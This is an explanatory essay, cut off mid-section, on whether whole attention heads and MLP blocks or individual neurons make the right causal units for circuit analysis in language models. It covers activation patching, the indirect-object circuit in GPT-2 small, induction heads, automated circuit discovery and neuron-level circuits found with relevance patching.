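# Are whole attention heads and MLP blocks the right causal units in language models?

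## How a transformer is turned into a causal graph

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which of these parts produce a given behaviour, and how.

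To turn a transformer into a causal graph, researchers take parts of the model as nodes and draw an edge wherever the output of one part enters the input of another. They then intervene on nodes and edges to see which ones a given behaviour depends on. The nodes are usually whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Researchers dispute this choice because one head may help with several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share one job. The standard test case is GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

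### The residual stream

A transformer holds one vector for each token position and carries it up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding $e_i$, which represents the token and its position. Each component then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Nothing overwrites the vector, so the state at position $i$ after the last layer is a plain sum:

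$$x_i^{\text{final}} = e_i + \sum_{\text{heads } h} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks } m} m(x)_i$$

A final matrix converts this vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities follow from those.

However, before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation recentres the vector and rescales it by a factor that depends on all its entries. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights and treat the factor as a variable reweighting. The terms still add up, but how much each one affects a later component depends on the size of their sum.

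### Heads and MLP blocks

A head produces its output at position $i$ in three steps. It multiplies the residual vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector. It averages these value vectors with weights $A_{ij}$, its attention pattern. Then it multiplies the average by a matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the stream at $i$. Put together, and leaving out a constant inside the softmax:

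$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The four matrices occur only in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice to show that the two circuits can be studied separately. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, so every head in the second run is a linear map.

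The split limits what one head can do. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay". The head's QK half depends on the earlier and current words, and its OV half depends on the earlier and next words, so no term involves all three.

In GPT-2 small, a head's value vector has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, so each head reads from and writes to a small part of the stream. Even that can be more than a task needs. Elhage and colleagues give the example of looking back at pronouns to tell whether a text is in the first or third person. This requires moving very little information, but a head has a whole attention pattern and all its dimensions available for it.

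An MLP block works on one position at a time. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives it as $FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$, where $f$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Without biases, and written out term by term, this is

$$m(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{d_{\text{mlp}}} f(x \cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

Each term is one MLP neuron. Its key $k_n$ determines which residual vectors activate it, and $f(x \cdot k_n)$ is its activation. The neuron adds the vector $v_n$, scaled by this activation, to the stream. The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which makes 3,072 neurons per block in GPT-2 small. An MLP block is thus a sum of neurons, just as an attention layer is a sum of heads.

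### From a sum to a graph

The input to a head in layer 9, for example, is a sum, and one of its terms is the output of a head in layer 2. Multiplying the output matrix of the earlier head by an input matrix of the later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how much of the earlier head's output the later head reads. Any number of layers can lie between the two heads, so the graph has an edge from every component to every component in every later layer.

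Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Its nodes are the embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the logits. Counting layers from zero, a head in layer $\ell$ receives edges from $1 + 13\ell$ earlier nodes, an MLP block receives edges from those plus the 12 heads in its own layer, and the logits receive edges from all 157 other nodes. With one input per head, that comes to 11,611 edges. The total reaches 32,491 when each head has three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values. So the standard component graph already splits each head's input into three, but treats its output as a single unit.

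In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe a workflow in which researchers pick a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then explicitly choose the granularity of the graph, and only then prune it. The options they list include heads and MLP blocks, separate query, key and value activations, and individual neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. The additive stream permits all of these. A neuron adds its vector to the stream just as a head does, so additivity allows heads and MLP blocks to be nodes but is not a reason to prefer them.

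### Intervening on a node

Most experiments use pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. The clean prompt $x$ might be "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", and the corrupted prompt $x'$ might be "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". A metric $M$ compares the two answers, for instance by taking the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The activation of node $u$ is $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one.

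Activation patching replaces one with the other and measures the change:

$$\Delta_u = M\big(x \mid \operatorname{do}(z_u := z'_u)\big) - M(x)$$

The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter sets. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses the absolute value of this difference. A large effect shows that the node carries something that differs between the two prompts and that the output depends on it. The effect does not reveal anything the prompts have in common, so comparing "keys" with "key" will not show what makes the model expect a verb at all.

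The direction of the swap also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the node is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the node is sufficient to restore it. Causal tracing, which has been used to look for stored facts, is a form of denoising. The two tests can give different results. Suppose that node C needs both A and B. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A does nothing because B is still clean, but denoising A is enough to restore the behaviour. An experimenter who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss nodes that C depends on.

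*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that people tend to conclude too much from a successful patch. In its view, the patch shows that intervening on a set of components is enough to shift the output on average, but not that the set is *the* mechanism, because other pathways might do equally well. A claim of necessity is about what would have happened on a particular input, and stating it requires a model of what stays fixed. The paper still endorses running both noising and denoising in practice. I think the dispute is about how much to read into the word "necessary", and it applies to neurons and learned features as much as to heads.

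Ablation needs no partner prompt for each example. It sets the activation to zero or to an average over some reference set $D$ of inputs:

$$\operatorname{do}(z_u := 0) \quad \text{or} \quad \operatorname{do}(z_u := \bar z_u), \qquad \bar z_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[z_u(x)]$$

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a node's output. Later components may rely on the node's average output as a constant offset, in which case zeroing it does damage unrelated to the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They replaced a node's output with its average over sentences of the same template with three unrelated names, which removes information about which name appears but preserves the information that there is a name. A drop in performance after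 an ablation shows that the behaviour depended on something in the node, but doesn't identify what. The node may still have mattered even if performance holds up, because Wang and colleagues found heads that take over a job only when the heads that normally do it are ablated.

Patching costs a run of the model for every node or edge. An attribution score estimates the effect for all edges at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ it is

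$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{v} M(x)$$

where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it can rank candidates but does not itself establish a causal effect. The approximation can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with true patching effects and found a weak fit ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the scores about twice too large. The error can also go the other way. Where the metric is locally flat the gradient is close to zero, even if the full swap would change the output a good deal; *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the method. The remedy of Hanna and colleagues is to average the gradient over several blends of the clean and the corrupted input, five in their experiments.

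*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the improved score with relevance patching, another fast method, on the same examples. The two methods' scores for components had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. This matters for the choice of unit because researchers can check the estimates for 156 components by patching each one, but they mostly have to trust the estimates for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

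### Circuits and faithfulness

Once they have scores, researchers keep the parts that matter and discard the rest. What remains is a circuit, a subgraph $C$ of the model's full graph $G$ that they hold responsible for the behaviour. To run it on its own, they ablate everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues do this edge by edge, so that the input to node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

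with $i_{uv} = 1$ for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. (Here $z_u$ is the activation in the current run, which earlier replacements may already have altered.) Finding such a subgraph establishes that these parts can carry the behaviour. It does not show that no smaller set would do, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically do not claim this.

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives. If the full model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $c$, then

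$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Wang and colleagues instead measure faithfulness as the difference between the model's score and the circuit's. On the task with the two names, the full model's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Their circuit of 26 heads reaches 87% of that difference, falling short by 0.46.

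High faithfulness shows that the circuit is enough when the rest of the model is ablated in that particular way. It does not rule out that the intact model also uses other parts. If a model ran two identical circuits side by side, either one would be faithful. Wang and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they tested a cruder circuit that left out two of the classes of heads they had found. The gap between this circuit and the full model was only 0.1, but it grew when they knocked out further heads in both.

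### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

A node can also be a feature instead of a piece of the architecture. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the subject being plural or the text being in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The first work on circuits, in image models, used features as nodes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition is coarser.

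If every unit of the architecture carried exactly one feature, the two kinds of graph would coincide. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things or carry out several unrelated functions. One explanation for this observation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions or units by using overlapping directions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Features are also sparse, meaning most are absent from most texts, so overlapping ones seldom interfere with each other.

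Two neurons are enough to show the difference between polysemanticity and superposition. If one feature lies along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The features are not in superposition, though, because rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. If the same plane instead holds three features at 120 degrees to one another, they are in superposition, because there are more features than axes and no rotation can give each feature its own.

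Units can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons. Two features that tend to occur together may share a neuron, or training may settle on a good enough solution that happens to mix them. Sometimes the computation itself requires mixtures. For example, a network can compute the product $xy$ from the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$, and its neurons will then respond to both $x$ and $y$ even though the problem has only two variables. Some features may also not be directions at all. The explanation affects how to recover the features. A change of axes is enough if they are only rotated away from the neurons, but superposition requires finding more directions than there are dimensions.

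### Which vectors have meaningful coordinates

The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so it doesn't make sense to study them individually. Suppose we rotate the stream by a matrix $R$, and change every output matrix $W_O$ to $R W_O$ and every input matrix $W_I$ to $W_I R^\top$. Since $W_I R^\top R x = W_I x$, each component receives the same input as before, and the model behaves the same, if we set aside the details of layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis.

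The hidden layer of an MLP block, by contrast, has a privileged basis, meaning that training has some reason to line features up with the coordinate axes. This is because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating a vector before applying it gives a different result from rotating afterwards. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first and then applying ReLU gives roughly (1.41, 0). The block's output has no privileged basis, because the down-projection has already mixed the neurons into the coordinates of the residual stream. A head's query, key, value and result vectors don't have one either.

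A neuron is therefore a natural candidate for a unit, unlike an individual coordinate of a head's output. But the incentive doesn't guarantee that neurons are easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues expected neurons to be tractable for this reason, but found it much harder to form hypotheses about them than about heads.

Dividing a head requires finding the right directions, and patching does not always expose a wrong one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen with a direction that is the sum of two unrelated ones. The first distinguishes the two prompts but has no downstream effect, and the second can affect the output but does not normally vary with the prompt. Patching along the sum transfers the difference between the prompts to the second direction, so the output changes as hoped, although the unpatched model does not use that route.

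### How much the choice changes the graph

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 144 heads and 156 components in total. The MLP blocks have 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 altogether. These counts grow if each component at each token position is a separate node, as it is for Wang and colleagues. Their 26 heads are 1.1% of all head-position pairs, which implies prompts of about 16 tokens.

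| Unit in GPT-2 small | Nodes | Nodes if 16 positions count separately |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 2,304 |
| MLP blocks | 12 | 192 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 589,824 |

Neurons outnumber components by a similar or greater factor in newer models. The five that Li and Subramani compared each have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Besides whole components and single neurons, the graph's nodes could also be dictionary features or directions inside a head. A dictionary feature is a direction learned by an auxiliary network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) that rewrites activations as a few active directions. Using directions inside a head would let one head count as several nodes.

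A good causal unit should make "this node causes that behaviour" both true and informative. If the whole model is a single node, the claim is true of every behaviour and therefore uninformative. Components may be uncomfortably close to that extreme. Li and Subramani found that much the same components recur across examples of a task, but that ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm as ablating the task's own. When they ablated neurons instead, the harm was specific to the task, but few of the same neurons recurred across its examples.

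## The case for whole heads and MLP blocks

The case for whole components starts with the architecture, which fixes a model's heads and MLP blocks, so nobody has to discover them. Any two researchers who study GPT-2 small begin with the same 156 components. Using whole components also avoids the error that comes with dictionary features, which depend on an auxiliary network and leave out whatever that network fails to reconstruct.

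For heads this takes a short derivation, because the usual description of an attention layer does not look like a sum. It stacks the averaged value vectors $r^h$ of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head:

$$\left[\,W_O^{1}\;\; W_O^{2}\;\cdots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

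The two sides are equal for any weights, so treating heads as separate nodes involves no approximation, and ablating a head deletes exactly its own term. Rescaling in layer normalisation complicates this a little. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that patching one component of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, barely changes the final scale factor. They add that zeroing components in the last few layers might change it more.

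Exactness is a reason to prefer whole components to learned features, but not to neurons. The better reason to keep a head whole is that it applies a single attention pattern to all 64 dimensions of its value vectors. Even if we split the head's output into directions, each direction still comes from the same positions in the same proportions. The head is therefore the smallest part of the model with its own attention pattern. This argument doesn't extend to MLP blocks, where each neuron has its own input weights, so the case for keeping those whole is mostly convenience.

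### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known evidence that a model's behavior can be explained in terms of heads is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can find the answer, "Mary", by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences from 15 such templates. Below, S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of "John", END is the last token, and 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

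Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which is activation patching restricted to chosen paths. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. They applied the replacement only along paths that reach a chosen target without passing through another head, and everything after the target ran as normal.

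Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the target. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary", while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. The first three heads attend strongly to "Mary" from END. To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the residual vector of a name directly through each head's OV circuit and on to the logits. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the name they attend to.

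Wang and colleagues next traced the name movers' queries to find what directs these heads to "Mary" and not "John". They found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend from END to S2. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to S1. They then traced the values of these S-inhibition heads back to the heads that detect the repetition.

| Class of head | Attends from → to | Role |
|---|---|---|
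| Previous token | token after S1 → S1 | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | S2 → S1 | Signals where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction | S2 → token after S1 | Signals the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition | END → S2 | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | END → "Mary" | Copies the name into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | END → earlier names | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
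| Backup name mover | END → varies by head | Copies the name if the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name "John" or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping the position did less than 8% as much. So the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the earlier "John", which researchers probably could not have learned from a list of important heads alone.

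Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting duplicate names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit.

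The account of the IOI circuit is incomplete. Ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit and the full model stay alike when both lose the same heads. The two stayed similar when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original difference. The circuit also contains no MLP blocks. The model could still do the task after losing any one block except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together, and Wang and colleagues left the blocks' role to future work. The IOI circuit therefore supports treating heads as units but provides almost no evidence about blocks.

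### Induction heads

Induction heads offer a simpler example, in which one head has one function that applies to any text. Elhage and colleagues discovered them in two-layer models without MLP blocks. An induction head completes repeated patterns. For example, in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it raises the probability of "ley". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "ley" records that "Durs" came before. At the second "Durs", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "ley" and copies it.

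*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens make this a hard test because the model can't rely on what it learned about which words go together.

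Their larger claim is that induction heads produce most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of heads. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at the same point as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they said it could be confounded.

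Later work has extended the causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On synthetic sequences, the two smaller models then performed at chance and the largest got much worse, while zeroing as many other heads had little effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head. In the paper's simplified transformer, three dimensions of the parameter space account for the head's emergence during training.

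A head that fits a behavioural definition may also do other things, and researchers have since found heads with several functions. The IOI circuit was an early hint of this. Its induction heads attend where one would expect, but later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to S1 rather than as a prediction of the next token.

### Automated discovery

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual patching. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the logits. At each node it tries removing every incoming edge $e$ in turn, by giving that edge its activation from the corrupted prompt. With $H$ as the graph that remains so far, the edge stays out if

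$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{e\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H\big) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the pruned graph's output probabilities are from the full model's, and a higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

One test was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

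ACDC is more practical with components as nodes than with neurons, because it tests edges one at a time. A graph of GPT-2 small with neurons as nodes would have more than 600 million edges between neurons alone. Accounts of the method still present it in terms of components. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives attention heads and MLP layers as its example nodes.

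However, the success on Greater-Than shows only that the search finds what people found by hand. It does not show that components are the right units, because Conmy and colleagues took earlier component-level circuits as the correct answers. They also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuits are known independently. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched with zeros. It was also sensitive to the choice of metric, and Conmy and colleagues say that it is not robust.

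### Heads that several tasks share

If every task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) raise this worry in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and test it by comparing IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt might describe "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and ask for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does badly at this task. Even Medium picks the right colour only 49.6% of the time, though it always names one of the three.

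Merullo and colleagues first reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then used the same method to trace the circuit for the Colored Objects task. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to direct the mover heads, which copy the answer. The repetition marks the name to avoid in IOI and the object to look for in Colored Objects. When they took the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit (78%) belonged to both. The IOI circuit also has three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, while the Colored Objects circuit instead has three heads that carry the question's content to the mover heads.

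Merullo and colleagues inferred from this that the two tasks share much of an algorithm. The three inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects but spread their attention over all the colours. To test the inference, the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

That rise is less impressive than it looks, since the intervention gives the model information about which answers are wrong, and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. Correcting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The unaltered mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, both changes that the IOI circuit predicts.

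Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They note that it is not automatic, since the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small share essentially no heads. But IOI and Colored Objects both require copying one item from a short list, so they are a favourable pair for finding overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the result as proof that reuse can occur and cautions against assuming it elsewhere. Li and Subramani also found that component circuits overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

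### Footholds

The models behind the classic results are now outdated, although researchers still use IOI in GPT-2 small as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

The main early test of whether the approach works on a large model used Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 80 layers of 64 heads each. Lieberum and colleagues studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They treated each head and each MLP block at each token position as a node, and found that 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some of the heads attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it, much as name movers copy names.

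Lieberum and colleagues were less successful in explaining how those heads choose the letter. On ordinary questions, the heads' queries and keys seemed to represent something like "the Nth item in a list", but this only partly explained their behaviour when random letters replaced A to D. Lieberum and colleagues also say that they treated whole MLP blocks as nodes only because they had not investigated them more deeply. They recommend that future work use neurons or groups of neurons, which they consider closer to the meaning of the computation. A node for a whole block can show that the block contributed at some position, but not which of its neurons were responsible.

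Elhage and colleagues were similarly modest. They left MLP blocks out of their models, noted that these blocks hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and said they aimed to give later research a foothold. Some researchers defend component circuits on the same grounds, as case studies that people can do before resolving superposition and that build the skills needed afterwards. This defence allows a head to have several functions as long as one dominates. If an induction head's other functions are minor, they distort the account of induction only slightly, but if the head mostly does something else on ordinary text, an account based on a few chosen prompts could be badly wrong.

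## The case for individual MLP neurons

The architecture allows researchers to split an MLP block into neurons, but most circuit researchers avoided doing so. Many neurons are polysemantic, and tracing a behaviour to a unit that nobody can describe explains little. Researchers also expected neuron graphs to be too large. If a model spreads the feature "the subject is plural" over a thousand neurons, a neuron graph needs a thousand nodes to represent it, while a feature graph needs one.

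In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They accept that concepts need not line up with neurons, but think earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of its hidden layer, and scored each unit's importance with a noisy method. After changing both, they found neuron circuits for a grammatical task that were about as small as circuits made from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

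### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder prompts put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", not "has". The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, 458,752 in total. For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it.

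They scored every neuron at every token position, kept the $k$ highest, and set the remaining neurons to their average activations. They measured faithfulness from a baseline with every neuron ablated, and they also measured completeness. Let $m(M)$ be the full model's gap between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, $m(\bar C)$ the gap when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap with every neuron ablated, all averaged over examples. Then

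$$ \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness detects duplicate circuits that faithfulness misses, because ablating one copy leaves the other working, so completeness stays well above 0.

Circuits built from the MLP's hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the block's output. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the hidden layer's privileged basis. Each active neuron adds a vector to the residual stream that affects many output coordinates at once, so a circuit made of output coordinates has to include many of them. The importance scores fit this explanation. They varied more in the hidden layer and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total effect.

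Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when Arora and colleagues scored both with integrated gradients. Like Hanna and colleagues, they averaged gradients, but over blends of each unit's own activations instead of blends of the inputs. The gap closed when they switched to a method called RelP. About 200 neurons, at most 0.05% of the model's total, were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The share is smaller if the same neuron matters at several positions.

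The hidden layer kept its advantage over other parts of the model when the scoring method used only one sentence from each pair, and when ablation set values to zero instead of the average. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, hidden neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did, and came close to SAE features.

These results are good evidence that agreement does not require thousands of neurons. However, the experiments ablate only the kind of unit under test, so the attention heads keep running and can still contribute to the choice of verb. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means only that 200 neurons restore what the MLP blocks contribute to that choice.

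The neurons in a small circuit also need not have one meaning each. The same 200 neurons could do unrelated work on other texts, and experiments on four agreement templates would not reveal this. Li and Subramani's finding that ablating neurons causes task-specific harm is more relevant to whether neurons do such unrelated work.

The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80% faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

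### How RelP scores a neuron

RelP, short for relevance patching, is the method that Li and Subramani compared with averaged gradients. Like an attribution score, it multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it uses the gradient of a simplified model that gives the same output as the real one on the given sentence.

The method needs a small adjustment for Llama's MLP blocks, which are gated. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_n$ and $u_n$, and its activation is a product:

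$$h_n = \operatorname{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x), \qquad \operatorname{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. RelP then works as follows.

1. Run the model normally on the sentence and store its activations.
2. Treat three kinds of quantity as constants, fixed at the values they had in that run: the scale factor in each layer normalisation, every attention weight $A_{ij}$, and the factor $\sigma(g_n \cdot x)$ in every neuron. Attention and normalisation are now linear, and each neuron computes $s_n\,(g_n \cdot x)(u_n \cdot x)$ with $s_n$ constant.
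3. Run one backward pass through this simplified model, halving the gradient wherever it goes through one of these products.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences.

For a neuron with activation $v(x)$ on the original sentence and $v(x')$ on its partner, the score is

$$\text{RelP}_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}(x)}{\partial v}$$

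averaged over all the training pairs. When there is no paired sentence, RelP uses zero in place of $v(x')$.

The halving prevents double counting. For a linear function, input times gradient equals the output, so the credit passed to the inputs adds up to the correct total. For a product of two linear terms, it equals twice the output. For example, if $g_n \cdot x = 2$ and $u_n \cdot x = 3$, and $\sigma(2)$ is held fixed at about 0.88, the neuron's activation is about $0.88 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.3$. Input times gradient gives 5.3 through each term, or 10.6 in total. Without the correction, credit would double at every MLP block on a path, and a path through ten blocks would receive 1,024 times the correct amount.

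RelP needs one backward pass, compared with the ten that Arora and colleagues used for integrated gradients. However, it fixes the attention weights, so it gives no credit for changing where a head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where other heads attend, and RelP would underrate a neuron that did the same. Arora and colleagues test the resulting circuits in the original model, so a serious omission should show up as low faithfulness. That check supports the agreement result but does not guarantee that RelP will work as well on a task that depends on redirecting attention.

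The advantage also seems specific to fine-grained units. When Arora and colleagues applied RelP to whole heads and MLP blocks on a standard benchmark, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of ordinary attribution patching.

### Inside the blocks that a circuit keeps

A component circuit that includes an MLP block includes all its neurons, whether or not the task uses them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, measured how many a circuit could do without. Instead of testing edges, they gave each node a trainable mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and mixed its clean and corrupted activations:

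$$h_i = m_i\, h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_i)\, h_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

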